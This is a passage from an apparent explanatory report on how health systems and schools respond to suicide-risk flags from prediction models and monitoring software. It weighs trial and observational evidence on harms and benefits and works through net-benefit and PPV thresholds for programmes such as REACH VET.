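The least intrusive response is to read the patient's chart, which is where REACH VET's clinicians start. This can reveal a missed appointment or an out-of-date treatment plan, which is worth fixing whatever the patient's risk of suicide. The downside for a patient flagged in error is that one more person reads their sensitive record and leaves a note in it.

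A caring message is a short letter, text or email that expresses concern, usually sent as one of a series. It takes a minute to read and requires no answer. But it can arrive on a bad day, or someone else in the household may see it, and the sender won't know.

A phone call interrupts people and may alarm them, especially if the caller has to explain that a computer picked them out. But a caller, unlike someone sending a message, can hear how the person reacts and change course or stop. REACH VET's evaluators found a 5% fall in documented attempts, but the program combines several responses, so this finding doesn't show which of them helped.

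A large trial gives some reason to doubt that responses this mild are harmless and should go to everyone a model flags.

### A mild response that may have done harm

Gregory Simon of Kaiser Permanente Washington and his colleagues published the trial in JAMA as *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022). They wanted a programme cheap enough to offer to very large numbers of people. In his planning slides, Simon hoped to cut the share of patients who harmed themselves from 4% to 3%, or one fewer person for every 100 offered help. He put the cost of hospital care for self-harm at about $9,000, so the programme would pay for itself at up to $90 a person, which is enough for messages and a website but not for therapy.

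The patients were adults at four US health systems who had reported on the depression questionnaire that they had thoughts of death or self-harm on at least half of recent days. The study did not use a prediction model to select them, but the procedure was otherwise much like a response to a model's flag, since a computer found the patients in health records and a stranger then contacted them.

The team randomly assigned 18,882 people to three groups before asking any of them to take part. The trial's protocol, *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*, calls this a modified Zelen design. It lets researchers measure the effect of offering a service to everyone eligible, including the many who would never volunteer for a study. One group continued with usual care, and the researchers never contacted them.

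People in the other two groups got a message through their online patient portal. It expressed concern, described a service and said they were free to decline (Simon and Shortreed, 2021, *Population-based outreach to prevent suicidal behavior among outpatients reporting frequent suicidal ideation*). Anyone who didn't answer got a reminder after three days, and the process started again four and eight weeks later.

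The service was one of two programmes, each lasting up to a year. In care management, a care manager regularly asked patients the Columbia screening questions, recommended follow-up care and passed the recommendations to their own clinicians. Skills training was a website that taught four skills from dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT), a structured treatment that reduces repeated self-harm. The skills were mindfulness, mindfulness of current emotion, paced breathing, and "opposite action", or acting against the urge that a painful emotion brings. A coach sent encouragement and reminders.

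| | Usual care | Care management | Skills training |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analyzed | 6,187 | 6,230 | 6,227 |
| Ever took part | n/a | 31% | 39% |
| Still taking part after 3 months | n/a | 26% | 12% |
| Still taking part after 9 months | n/a | 17% | 2% |
| Harmed themselves within 18 months, including deaths | 162 | 172 | 206 |
| Estimated 18-month rate | 3.10% | 3.27% | 3.92% |
| Hazard ratio against usual care (97.5% interval) | n/a | 1.07 (0.84 to 1.37) | 1.29 (1.02 to 1.64) |

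(The JAMA abstract prints 3.27% for usual care as well. This is almost certainly a slip, because 162 people out of 6,187 is a smaller share than 172 out of 6,230. Psychiatric News' *Two Low-Intensity Outreach Programs Fail to Reduce Self-Harm Risk, Study Finds* (2022) gives 3.10%.)

Care management made no detectable difference to the rate of self-harm. People offered skills training harmed themselves at a rate 29% higher than people offered neither programme (hazard ratio 1.29), or about one additional person for every 120 offered the training. The confidence interval for this increase runs from 2% to 64%, so the training probably increased self-harm, but the size of the increase is very uncertain. There were 45 deaths across the three groups, too few to show an effect on deaths.

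#### Why might it have happened?

Simon and Shortreed asked whether the result came from the way health systems record self-harm. Someone in touch with a coach might be more likely to go to hospital after harming themselves, or to tell staff that the injury was deliberate. They had planned two checks for this. Counting only self-harm that led to death or hospitalization gave a hazard ratio of 1.34, which was no longer statistically significant with fewer events but was about the same as before, and that is evidence against a recording problem. Adding injuries that clinicians had not originally coded as self-harm reduced the ratio to 1.17, also not significant, so a recording problem remains possible.

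To explain this result, the researchers suggested that dissatisfaction with such limited help led some patients to "become more discouraged", as quoted in The Mental Elf's *Low intensity treatments for self-harm or suicidal behaviour*. People who started a programme and gave it up within three months had the highest risk of self-harm, and those who had declined the invitation had the lowest, according to NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults* (2022).

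That pattern proves little by itself, since people who drop out may have been doing worse to begin with. But the team assigned people to the three groups at random, so such people should have been equally common in each. Their presence can't explain why the skills group as a whole did worse than the usual care group. Disappointment as an explanation also fits the participation figures, since about 1,650 people started skills training and dropped out within three months, compared with about 315 in care management.

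Others blamed the treatment or its delivery. The Mental Elf questioned taking four skills out of a full therapy and teaching them without in-person contact. In an editorial quoted by Psychiatric News, Barbara Stanley and Lisa Dixon suggested that the delivery may have failed rather than the therapeutic approach. Simon told the NIH Collaboratory that, without real-time feedback, the team could not tell how patients were reacting to the messages.

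A reminder might also do harm by making people dwell on the events that led to a suicide attempt. Mad in America's *Researchers Find Brief Intervention for Preventing Self-Harm Ineffective* quotes a researcher named Witt, who raised this possibility about an earlier trial of a brief treatment given in hospital after an attempt.

Of these explanations, disappointment fits the participation figures best, but the trial did not test it directly.

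The harm would have gone unnoticed without the usual-care group. The team had expected about 3.75% of patients to harm themselves, so a health system that ran only the skills programme and saw 3.92% would have had no reason for alarm. Even the board monitoring the trial's safety had trouble judging the harm, because an ethics committee had ruled that interim checks must leave out people who refused a programme. Those people had the lowest risk, and patients in usual care had no programme to refuse, so the exclusions made the programmes look worse than they were. A warning signal appeared in 2019, but it fell below the threshold once programmers added the refusers back, and the trial continued.

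Better targeting might not have helped, because when Simon and Shortreed compared patients by their model-predicted suicide risk, skills training looked about equally bad at every level, though the estimates were imprecise. SPRC's *Outreach Programs vs. Usual Care for Self-Harm Prevention* (2022) points out that all the patients in the trial already had access to specialist mental health care, and people without it might respond differently. REACH VET's calls also differ from the trial's outreach, since they come from a clinician who has read the chart and can hear the patient's reply.

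### Safety plans, lethal means and therapy

Making a safety plan requires a conversation in which the person is willing to talk about what a crisis is like for them. Dams, Kinnard and colleagues (2025), in *Is the Veterans Affairs Suicide Prevention in Emergency Department Intervention*, studied patients whom VA emergency departments had screened as at risk. Among the 7,024 who went home, those who made a safety plan had 26% lower odds of dying from any cause within a year, but were no more likely to attend a mental health appointment within 30 days.

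This support is weaker than it sounds because the team did not look at suicide deaths separately and the plans were not assigned at random. Patients who were calmer, healthier or more willing to accept help may have been more likely to complete one. For someone who was never going to attempt suicide, the harm of making a plan is an uncomfortable conversation and a document in the chart.

Counselling on access to lethal means is a conversation about making the home safer during a crisis, often with a relative's help. The reasoning is that suicidal impulses can pass quickly, so extra time and distance may save a life. This counselling does not depend on knowing who is at highest risk, so it suits a weak prediction better than most responses do. McCarthy's research on veterans supports offering it regardless of a person's risk score. Someone flagged in error loses some convenience and may resent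 the questions, particularly if the clinician presents the advice as an order.

Full therapy has much better evidence than the reduced version in Simon's trial. *Pharmacological and Non-Pharmacological Interventions for Non-Suicidal Self-Injury* describes a trial that assigned 173 adolescents to DBT or supportive therapy. After six months, 44.2% of the DBT group had stopped harming themselves, compared with 27.3% of the supportive therapy group, and the gap remained six months later. Such trials recruit people who agree to treatment, whereas a model flags people who have not asked for help.

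Therapy also takes a lot of time. One British programme listed in *The Effectiveness of Dialectical Behavior Therapy in Reducing Self‐Directed Violence and Suicidality* offered 48 hours of individual sessions and 120 hours in a group over 48 weeks. A person who doesn't need this can decline it, but if they accept, they may take a place someone else was waiting for. *Pragmatic randomised controlled trial of two brief community practice-based interventions for self-harm* (Lockwood, Goodwin and colleagues, 2025) tested six-week programmes partly because longer treatments are hard to get. Simon's result is a reason to test short programmes rather than abandon them.

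### Emergency evaluation and police visits

In an emergency evaluation, a physician decides whether someone is in immediate danger. The person may come willingly, or the police may bring them. In a welfare check, officers go to someone's home to see whether that person is safe.

Some of the best evidence on what happens next comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) describes the process there. A worried relative or neighbour calls a hotline, and a county official called a delegate decides whether the report is serious enough. If it is, the police take the person to an emergency department. Police officers and physicians can also start the process.

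Calls reach delegates at random, and some delegates approve 73% of them while others approve 95%. Emanuel and colleagues used this difference to estimate how being taken in for evaluation affects people whose calls only some delegates would approve. They found no significant effect on violent crime charges or on deaths by suicide or overdose. The estimates suggested harm but were very imprecise. The estimates also combine the effects of the police journey, the evaluation and, for most people, a hospital stay, so they don't isolate the effect of police involvement.

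### Involuntary hospitalization

In about 78% of the study's 16,630 evaluations, the physician hospitalized the person against their will, at first for up to five days. Comparing these people with those sent home would be misleading, because physicians presumably hospitalize the people who seem to be in most danger. A higher death rate among those hospitalized could simply mean that the physicians had judged the danger correctly.

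Emanuel and colleagues avoided this problem by using disagreements between physicians. When a physician in the emergency department finishes a case, they take the most urgent one waiting, so which physician evaluates a patient is largely a matter of chance. Physicians' hospitalization rates vary widely, from 64% of the people they evaluate at the 5th percentile to 93% at the 95th.

An invented example shows how this identifies the effect. Suppose Dr A hospitalizes 900 of every 1,000 patients, Dr B hospitalizes 600, and their patients are alike. Then Dr A would hospitalize about 300 in every 1,000 whom Dr B would send home. If 17 of every 1,000 patients die under Dr A and 14 under Dr B, the three additional deaths must come from those 300, since both physicians treat everyone else the same way. Hospitalization therefore raised the risk of death in that group by 3 ÷ 300, or one percentage point.

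The real calculation compares physicians at the same hospital, in the same month and at the same time of day, and measures each physician's tendency to hospitalize from their other cases. It found that hospitalization raised the probability of dying by suicide or drug overdose within three months from 1.1% to 2.1%, and the probability of a violent crime charge from 3.3% to 5.9%.

The method assumes that the physician affects later outcomes only through the decision to hospitalize. Nobody can fully test this assumption, but it is more plausible because different physicians treat patients on the ward. The team also checked that patients' recorded characteristics did not predict whether they got a strict or a lenient physician.

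Disruption to people's lives is one likely cause. Earnings fell by $1,128 in the quarter after the evaluation, about 19% of what employed people had been making. Among people who had not stayed in a homeless shelter during the previous year, shelter use rose by 1.5 percentage points in the first month. The team found little support for another explanation, that people lose their tolerance for drugs in hospital and then return to their old dose.

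The result applies to "judgment calls", meaning people whom some physicians would hospitalize and others would not. They made up about 43% of the sample, which covered adults under 65 having their first evaluation. The result does not apply to people so clearly in danger that every physician would hospitalize them. Allegheny County also hospitalizes an unusually large share of the people it evaluates. In a place that hospitalizes a smaller share, the borderline patients would be more seriously ill and might benefit.

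None of these people were there because of a risk score. But if a score did lead to someone's hospitalization, it would most likely do so by swaying an undecided physician, and Emanuel and colleagues found harm in those undecided cases. A score might change that if it predicted which borderline patients a hospital stay would help, which is a different task from predicting who is at risk.

### When school software sends the alert

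Thousands of US school districts use software that scans what students write on school accounts and devices. Automated flags from this software do reach families and the police. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 companies that sell this monitoring. Twelve said they monitored students around the clock, and only six said a human team reviewed what the software flagged. Two offered a crisis response in which their own staff could contact the police.

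Fortune (2025) reports that Gaggle, one of the largest, has staff look at a screenshot of the flagged text before alerting the school. In an emergency they phone school officials, and in rare cases where nobody answers they may ask the police for a welfare check. GoGuardian sells a similar product called Beacon. When it launched Beacon, GoGuardian said schools could have alerts outside school hours sent to parents and emergency responders.

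#### How often the alarms are false

Companies seldom publish their error rates, so the best counts come from individual districts. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that Gaggle sent more than 1,200 alerts in ten months in Lawrence, Kansas, and that school officials judged almost two-thirds to be nonissues. More than 200 of the alerts came from homework. One student said the software had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

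These figures are not a PPV for suicide attempts, because Gaggle also flags violence, bullying and nudity, and an alert that officials took seriously did not necessarily involve a student in danger. Nobody has followed up with the students to find out whether they were in danger.

Lurye reports that in Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations, about one for every seven alerts, under a state law that allows compulsory mental health evaluations. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, said that many children remember such evaluations as traumatic. These figures don't show how many of the 72 were in real danger, and the Allegheny findings can't tell us either, because that study excluded everyone under 18.

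#### Two nights in Neosho

Neosho, a Missouri city of about 13,000 people where the schools use Beacon, has seen both the best and the worst of this system. One night a girl texted a friend that she was about to attempt suicide. Beacon alerted the head counsellor, who contacted the police. The girl's mother and an officer reached her after the attempt had begun and rushed her to hospital, according to a New York Times report quoted in NextDraft's *Talking Out of School*.

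On another night, police woke the family of a 16-year-old because of a poem she had written years earlier. They realized within a few minutes that it was a false alarm, but her mother called it "one of the worst experiences of her life", according to Techdirt's *Always-On School Surveillance Tech Is Sending Cops To Deal With At-Risk Students*. Her father objected that the school had sent armed officers instead of a social worker.

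The response was much the same on both nights, even though one girl had said she intended to act that night and the other had written a poem. If somebody had checked the date of the poem or phoned the girl's parents first, the police might never have gone. Neosho sends an officer to a student's home about three times a year, so there would be time to check first in most cases without delaying the response in the others.

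Reason's *Does Spying on Laptops Really Prevent High School Suicides?* (2024) reports what a school counsellor told the mother of the girl who had written the poem. The counsellor said she had felt she had no choice, because she could not have forgiven herself if she had done nothing and the girl had come to harm. Emanuel and colleagues describe similar pressure on physicians to hospitalize patients. Everyone can see a death that follows an ignored alert, but a family frightened by a needless visit mostly deals with it alone.

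#### What schools and companies say

In The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*, Neosho's school police chief, Tim Lewis, says the alerts get some students the services they need to stay in school. Lawrence officials say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Gaggle has claimed that it saved 5,790 lives between 2018 and 2023, but EFF, a digital rights group, says that figure rests on "shaky metrics" the company designed itself.

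The Neosho rescue suggests that the alerts can help. But counting the lives saved requires knowing what would have happened without the alerts, and a student's survival after an alert doesn't show that. Newsday reported in 2025 that no independent study had shown that the software reduces student suicides.

A company that sells alerts to schools can't assume that they will be free to respond gently. After a Gaggle alert about an offensive joke, police in Tennessee arrested a 13-year-old girl, who according to her mother was strip-searched and spent the night in a cell. Companies also attribute the worst outcomes to misuse, and Gaggle's chief executive told Lurye that he wished the school had treated the incident as "a teachable moment, not a law enforcement moment". But state law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police, so the school may have had little discretion.

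### Slower harms

Some costs appear long after the response, and the evidence for them varies a great deal.

The effect on staff time is the easiest to observe. According to Reason, Neosho's director of counselling told the New York Times that alerts took up about a quarter of his working hours and about a third of other counsellors' time. These are staff estimates, but they are large, and students who ask for help in person need the same counsellors. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote a RAND report on school monitoring, told Newsday that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention in schools that lack counsellors.

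Students have also lost privacy. Vancouver Public Schools in Washington accidentally gave reporters access to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents, some about suicide attempts. Anyone with the link could read them. According to Newsday, at least six students in those records had potentially been outed to school officials after writing about their sexuality or gender. Gaggle has since begun restricting access to its screenshots after 72 hours.

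The evidence on trust is thinner. Durham Public Schools in North Carolina stopped using Gaggle after a self-harm alert reportedly led to a student being outed to their family, and another student raised concerns about losing trust in teachers. The board decided the risk to students' relationships with adults was too great. Emanuel and colleagues cite research in which psychiatric patients who felt coerced into hospital were more likely to attempt suicide later. This does not prove that coercion was the cause, because patients who were already more unwell may also have faced more coercion.

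Of the possible harms, concealment could do the most damage to prediction itself. Future of Privacy Forum (2021) warned that students who know they are being watched may hesitate to search for help. A Vancouver counsellor told Fortune that Gaggle was good at catching suicide and self-harm, but that students "find a workaround" once they know about it. One counsellor's observation doesn't show how many students do this or whether they also stop confiding in adults. If patients responded to REACH VET's calls in the same way, they would answer the screening questions less candidly, and clinicians would lose information that the model doesn't have.

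The harm of being labeled by a flag is mostly hypothetical. A note about suicide risk stays in a chart, and a later clinician may read it as a diagnosis or take the patient's physical complaints less seriously. Only 6% of the veterans whom REACH VET flagged later received a chart warning, which suggests that VA staff do not treat a flag as conclusive. Involuntary hospitalization has much more serious lasting effects, which can include stigma, the loss of some legal rights and difficulty keeping custody of a child.

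### How much confidence each response needs

A score like REACH VET's is enough to justify reading a chart or making a careful call, because those do little harm to someone flagged in error and can help with other problems. It isn't enough to justify sending the police, however high the person ranks, because that decision requires knowing what the person has said or done in the past few hours. Setting a threshold requires putting numbers on these harms, but even without numbers, sending the police requires very different evidence from reading a chart or making a call.

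| Response | Main cost to someone who would not have attempted suicide | Confidence it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Chart review | Another person reads the record | A score above the threshold |
| Caring messages | An unwelcome reminder, or a loss of privacy at home | A score above the threshold, and an easy way to stop the messages |
| Phone call | Surprise and worry | A score above the threshold, and a chart review that finds no reason not to call |
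| Safety plan | A difficult conversation and a document in the chart | Suicidal thoughts or a recent attempt, or the person's own wish for a plan |
| Counselling on lethal means | Inconvenience, and possibly resentment | Little: any reason for concern, if the person is willing to talk |
| Therapy | Many hours, and a place that someone else may need | A clinician's assessment of need, and the person's agreement |
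| Emergency evaluation | Hours in hospital, sometimes after a journey with the police | Recent words or behaviour that suggest immediate danger |
| Police visit | Fear, and lost trust in whoever called | Strong signs of an attempt under way or about to happen, and nobody else who can get there in time |
| Involuntary hospitalization | Loss of liberty and earnings, and possibly a higher risk of death | Clear danger found in person, which no voluntary care can manage |

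## Setting the threshold

The level of confidence needed to justify a response can be calculated from how much the response helps and how much it harms people who did not need it. Phone calls and hospital evaluations differ in both, so a health system that uses one model to trigger them needs a separate threshold for each.

### Weighing help against harm

Let p be the probability that a person will attempt suicide during the prediction window if nobody acts. Let H be the harm of acting when the person would not have made an attempt, and B the expected benefit of acting when they otherwise would have. Acting brings the benefit B with probability p and the harm H with probability 1 − p, so on average it does more good than harm when

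p × B > (1 − p) × H

which is the same as

p > H / (H + B)

The fraction on the right is the threshold probability. If B is 99 times H, the threshold is 1%. If B is 9 times H, it is 10%.

B is easy to overstate, because a response often fails to prevent the attempt. In an invented example, the unit is the harm of one needless phone call, and preventing an attempt is worth 1,000 units. If a call prevents one attempt in ten, it is worth 100 units to someone who would otherwise make an attempt, minus 1 for the intrusion of the call. B is then 99 and the threshold is 1%. If a call prevents one attempt in 20, the threshold doubles to 2%. If it prevents none, B is negative and no probability is high enough to justify calling.

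Now suppose that an involuntary admission prevents half of all attempts, and that a needless admission is as bad as 50 needless calls. Then B is 500 − 50, or 450, and the threshold is 50/500, or 10%. Both assumptions favor admission. Many people would consider losing their liberty much worse than 50 phone calls, and the Allegheny County findings suggest that B may be negative for patients about whom physicians disagree.

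H can also be close to zero or even negative. If a call leads staff to rebook a missed appointment, it may benefit someone who would never have attempted suicide. Staff time limits how many such calls can be made, and it should also be counted in H.

There is often no single best threshold for a model, because people, including clinicians, differ in whether they worry more about missing a suicide or intervening needlessly (Seyedsalehi and Fazel, 2024, *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*). The threshold for admission might also reasonably be higher for a patient with plenty of support at home than for one who lives alone.

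The rule also works only if the model is calibrated. If a model overstates every risk threefold, a clinic that sets its threshold at 3% will act once the true risk reaches 1%. REACH VET avoids this problem because it uses only patients' ranking, but for the same reason its cut-off doesn't correspond to any stated balance of harm and benefit.

### The net benefit of one month's list

The same reasoning can be applied to a whole list. Each true positive is worth B and each false positive costs H, so the total is TP × B − FP × H. Dividing by B expresses the total in true positives. The ratio H/B equals pt/(1 − pt), where pt is the threshold probability, and dividing by the number of patients, N, gives the usual formula for net benefit:

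net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × pt/(1 − pt)

At a threshold of 10%, the formula gives missing one person nine times the weight of one unnecessary intervention. *Assessing violence risk in first-episode psychosis* explains this weighting for a different risk tool.

In an average month of the 2018 data from Harris and colleagues, 325 of the patients whom REACH VET's model flagged attempted or died by suicide within 30 days, and 5,951 did neither. Without the division by N, the result stays in people:

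- at a threshold of 1%: 325 − 5,951 × 0.01/0.99 ≈ +265
- at a threshold of 10%: 325 − 5,951 × 0.10/0.90 ≈ −336

With the invented values above, the same list justifies phone calls but not hospital admissions.

The +265 means that the list is as valuable as one with 265 true positives and no false positives. It is not the number of attempts the calls would prevent, which depends on how well they work. A 5% reduction, which VA's evaluation found for REACH VET as a whole, would mean about 17 fewer attempts a month.

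Net benefit is zero when the threshold equals the PPV, here 5.2%, so acting on everyone on a list is better than acting on nobody if the PPV is above the threshold. But the PPV is an average, and risk is higher at the top of the list than at the bottom. A list with a PPV of 5.2% could end with people whose risk is well below 1%, or it could leave out thousands whose risk is above 1%. To decide where the list should stop, VA would need to know the risk of people near the cut-off.

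Using a model should also have a higher net benefit than calling everyone or calling no one. Calling no one has a net benefit of zero. Calling all 6.3 million patients would reach all 2,236 who attempted or died by suicide that month, but at a threshold of 1% the net benefit would be about −61,000. *Predicting suicides among US Army soldiers* made the same comparison for a model that predicts suicide after soldiers leave the service, and found that using the model was better than intervening with everyone or no one over a range of plausible thresholds.

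If only deaths count as true positives, the REACH VET list has 3.4 of them and a net benefit of about −60 at the 1% threshold. But preventing a death is worth far more than preventing an attempt that the person would have survived, so the threshold for deaths should be much lower than 1%, and the negative net benefit is not a reason to stop calling. The list breaks even for deaths if B is about 1,850 times H.

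### Is a PPV below 1% too low?

In 2019, Belsher and colleagues published a systematic review of suicide prediction models in JAMA Psychiatry. The models' overall accuracy was mostly good, according to the summary in *Developing a risk prediction model for death at first suicide attempt*. But most of the 17 models had a positive predictive value below 1%, meaning that fewer than 1% of the people they flagged died by suicide. Belsher and colleagues suggested that this might rule out any practical use.

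Simon, Shortreed and Coley (2019) replied in *Positive Predictive Values and Potential Success of Suicide Prediction Models*, a letter to the journal. Kessler, who had refined the VA's model, also challenged the conclusion. *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients* (Ross, Zuromski and colleagues, 2021) summarizes the counter-argument: the value of a prediction also depends on how bad the outcome is and how well the response works.

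Doctors in other branches of medicine routinely act on low probabilities. In *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization*, Kessler and colleagues give the example of statins for adults with mildly raised cholesterol. The annual PPV is 0.75%, and preventing one case of cardiovascular disease takes nearly 500 person-years of treatment. Ross and colleagues note that US guidelines recommend offering anticoagulants to people with an irregular heartbeat once their annual risk of stroke exceeds a threshold of 0.6% to 2%.

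These comparisons show that a PPV below 1% does not disqualify a model, but they are based on the assumption that the treatment works, so they don't establish that suicide prediction is worthwhile. Critics also had reason to fear "excessive intrusion or coercion", because a PPV high enough to justify a phone call can be far too low to justify an involuntary admission.

### How accurate a model has to be to pay for itself

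Ross and colleagues tried to settle the matter by calculating the PPV a model would need. They simulated US adults with a primary care doctor and divided them into 1,000 equal groups, from the lowest suicide risk to the highest. In each simulated year, some people in each group attempt suicide, and 8.8% of those attempts are fatal. Some people die of other causes. The simulation follows everyone for life.

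In this population, the 1% of people at highest risk have a 15.4% chance of attempting suicide within a year, compared with 0.008% for the 90% at lowest risk. The team specified how accurately a hypothetical model could identify the high-risk groups, then varied that accuracy.

Everyone the imaginary model flags has a short appointment, costing $76, and is offered one of two responses. One is follow-up contact, with a safety plan and a few phone calls. The other is cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment that works on patterns of thought and behaviour. The researchers took the effects of both from meta-analyses and assumed they would last 12 months. They called a programme cost-effective if it cost no more than $150,000 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), one year of life in full health.

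| | Follow-up contact | Cognitive behavioural therapy |
|---|---|---|
| What it involves | About four calls over six months | About 12 sessions |
| Health care cost per person | $96 | $1,088 |
| Assumed reduction in attempts | 17% | 53% |
| Assumed share of people who accept | 99% | 90% |
| PPV needed for attempts | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| PPV needed for deaths | 0.07% | 0.2% |

Therapy costs 11 times as much as follow-up contact but needs only about twice the PPV. This is because therapy prevents about three times as many attempts and, once the cost of the appointment is included, is only about seven times as expensive.

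In one of the simulations, the same flags justified one response but not the other. The hypothetical model flagged 25% of the people who had the outcome and 5% of those who did not. Follow-up contact cost $107,000 per QALY, which was within the limit. Therapy cost $221,000 per QALY, which was over it, although it would have prevented three times as many deaths.

At the required PPV of 0.8%, a health system has to contact about 127 people to reach one who would otherwise attempt suicide within the year. Since follow-up contact prevents only 17% of attempts, it has to contact roughly 750 people to prevent one, at a cost of about $130,000. If contact prevented half as large a share of attempts, the required PPV would double to 1.6%, as the threshold rule implies. The required PPV barely changed when the team halved or doubled the assumed suicide rate in the population.

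The $150,000 limit is also a choice. With a limit of $50,000, a model that flagged 5% of people without the outcome would need a sensitivity of 57%, rather than 17%, to justify follow-up contact.

#### Comparing like with like

The simulation runs in one-year steps, so its required PPVs are yearly. REACH VET's PPV for death, 0.054%, covers only 30 days, so it would be wrong to compare it directly with the requirement of 0.07% and conclude that the model is too inaccurate even for phone calls.

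Multiplying the one-year risk concentration in VA's programme overview (15) by Harris and colleagues' annual suicide rate for all VA patients (34.2 per 100,000) gives a rough yearly PPV of 0.5% for deaths. The true figure may be nearer 0.3%, because the one-month risk concentration was 19 in the 2018 data, compared with 33 in VA's overview. Either figure would meet both requirements for deaths. No such estimate is needed for attempts and deaths combined, because the PPV is already 5.2% after 30 days and can only rise over a year.

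#### What the calculation leaves out

In this simulation, almost the only harm to someone flagged in error is the cost of care, plus lost time in a second version of the analysis. Ross and colleagues left out harms such as stigma and side benefits such as relief from depression because they had no primary care data on either. They also left out the costs of training staff and fitting a model into a clinic's routine. Counting fear, loss of privacy and damaged trust would raise the required PPV.

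The assumed effects are a bigger problem, because most of the evidence for them came from people who had sought help at an emergency department, often after an attempt. Ross and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knew how well the responses would work for outpatients whom a health system approached unprompted, so they recommended pilot projects rather than large-scale use.

Simon's outreach trial, published the following year, gives some reason for doubt. It found no detectable benefit from offering care management, and its confidence interval just excludes the 17% reduction that Ross and colleagues assumed for follow-up contact. Fewer than a third of the people offered care management took part, whereas the simulation assumed that 99% would accept. Care management differs from a safety plan with phone calls, but it is a similar kind of outreach. If such outreach prevents no attempts, it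 would not be worthwhile even with a perfect model.

Belsher's critics were therefore right that a low PPV alone is not enough reason to reject a model, and existing models seem accurate enough to justify inexpensive responses, provided those responses work. The evidence that they work for people who have not asked for help is weaker.

### Setting the cut-off in practice

REACH VET flags the 0.1% of patients at each facility with the highest predicted risk, which keeps the workload predictable. The length of the list depends on the number of patients, not on how much danger they are in, so it would stay the same if the suicide rate doubled. Meerwijk and colleagues report that the list reached about 6,800 people a month in 2021.

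Harris and colleagues say the 0.1% threshold was chosen because that group had a high suicide rate in the original study, but that rate does not show that the list should exclude everyone below the threshold. Levis and colleagues found that the top 1% of scores included 9.4% of the patients who died by suicide, compared with 1.9% for the top 0.1% in the data from Harris and colleagues. A list ten times as long would therefore include about five times as many of the patients who die by suicide. About one in 4,200 of the added patients would die by suicide in the following month, compared with one in 1,850 of those on the present list.

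If a call is worth making at the higher risk, it may well be worth making at just under half that risk, provided VA has the staff. A list of 63,000 names a month would be a much bigger job, although many would be repeated each month.

#### A fixed probability

A health system can instead flag everyone whose predicted risk exceeds a set probability. Jones, Hickman and colleagues tried this with records from New South Wales, Australia, in *Identifying key risk factors for intentional self‐harm, including suicide* (2025). Their model covered about 28,000 people a month who were receiving, or had recently received, methadone or buprenorphine for opioid dependence. It predicted each person's 30-day risk of suicide or of self-harm leading to hospital care.

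At a threshold of 0.15%, the model flagged about 5,160 people a month, or 18% of the group, including 69% of those who had the outcome. Choosing this threshold means accepting up to 666 needless screenings to reach one person at risk. The net benefit was about three times that of screening everybody. Only about 450 people a month were newly flagged, so the workload would be lighter than the monthly total suggests.

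The threshold sets the weight on false positives, so somebody has to choose it before calculating the net benefit. The net benefit curve can then show which model or strategy is best at that threshold. It can't find the best threshold, although Jones and colleagues describe it as a way of doing so.

With a fixed probability threshold, two people with the same predicted risk get the same response wherever they live, and the list of flagged people grows when risk rises. But the workload becomes unpredictable. A model that drifts out of calibration could quickly double the list, and staff who can't get through it will end up applying their own capacity limit, perhaps by working from the top of the list until the end of the week.

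#### Several tiers

A system can use several thresholds at once, one for each response. McCarthy suggests that VA might focus some efforts on patients with moderate risk, because they account for a substantial share of suicides. In the data from Levis and colleagues, nearly five times as many of the people who died by suicide were in the middle tier as in the top tier. VA could reserve phone calls for the people with the highest scores and have staff check the charts of a much larger group for missed appointments.

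Even a cheap response needs testing before a health system offers it to millions of people, as Simon's trial of skills training showed. Tiers also bring back NICE's concern that staff will treat the lowest tier as a reason to withhold care.

Some groups have a high enough risk to justify much more than a call. In *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors does not improve health records-based suicide risk prediction*, 11.1% of the highest-scoring 1% of visits to mental health specialists were followed by a suicide attempt within 90 days. That is well above the 1.7% threshold that Ross and colleagues calculated for therapy, even though their figure covers a full year. The rate for an older and much simpler model was 10.4%, so a clinic could probably gain more by matching the response to the score than by replacing the model.

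### Scoring only recent inpatients

Kessler has proposed applying another model only to patients who have recently been in hospital. He told Government Executive that VA could then find "three times as many" of the people who die by suicide, for the same money and effort.

The published figures support about twice as many. According to *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization*, about 1% of VA patients have a psychiatric admission in a given year, and they account for nearly 12% of VA suicides over the 12 months after discharge. The tenth of them with the highest scores make up 0.1% of all VA patients, the same share that REACH VET flags. This group accounted for 35% of the suicides among discharged patients, or about 4% of all VA suicides (35% of 12%), compared with about 2% for REACH VET. Kessler was describing ongoing research in the interview, so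 his higher number may come from a newer model.

"The same effort" is also doubtful. Flagging 0.1% of patients afresh every month involves about as many patient-months as following one such group for a year. But the paper describes intensive case management, with frequent appointments and staff who follow up with patients who miss one, and this takes far more work than a chart review and a phone call.

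The higher suicide rate among recent inpatients makes an expensive response easier to justify. In the tenth of patients with the highest predicted risk, the positive predictive value for death by suicide over 12 months was 1.0%, several times what Ross and colleagues require for therapy.

The risk is also highest just after discharge, so the threshold depends on how long the response lasts. Following 10% of patients for six months takes as much staff time as following 20% for three months or 60% for one month. The model's results imply 1.4 suicides per 100 patient-years of follow-up in the 10% group, 1.3 in the 20% group and 1.0 in the 60% group. If the response worked equally well in all three groups, following the smallest group for six months would save the most lives, though only slightly more than following 20% for three months.

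A model limited to recent inpatients would miss the roughly 88% of VA suicides that happen outside this group. VA could avoid this gap by running the model alongside REACH VET, but that would require more staff.

### When the better model depends on the threshold

Developers often compare models by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who has the outcome than to one who doesn't. The AUC summarizes the whole ranking, but a programme acts only on the people above its threshold.

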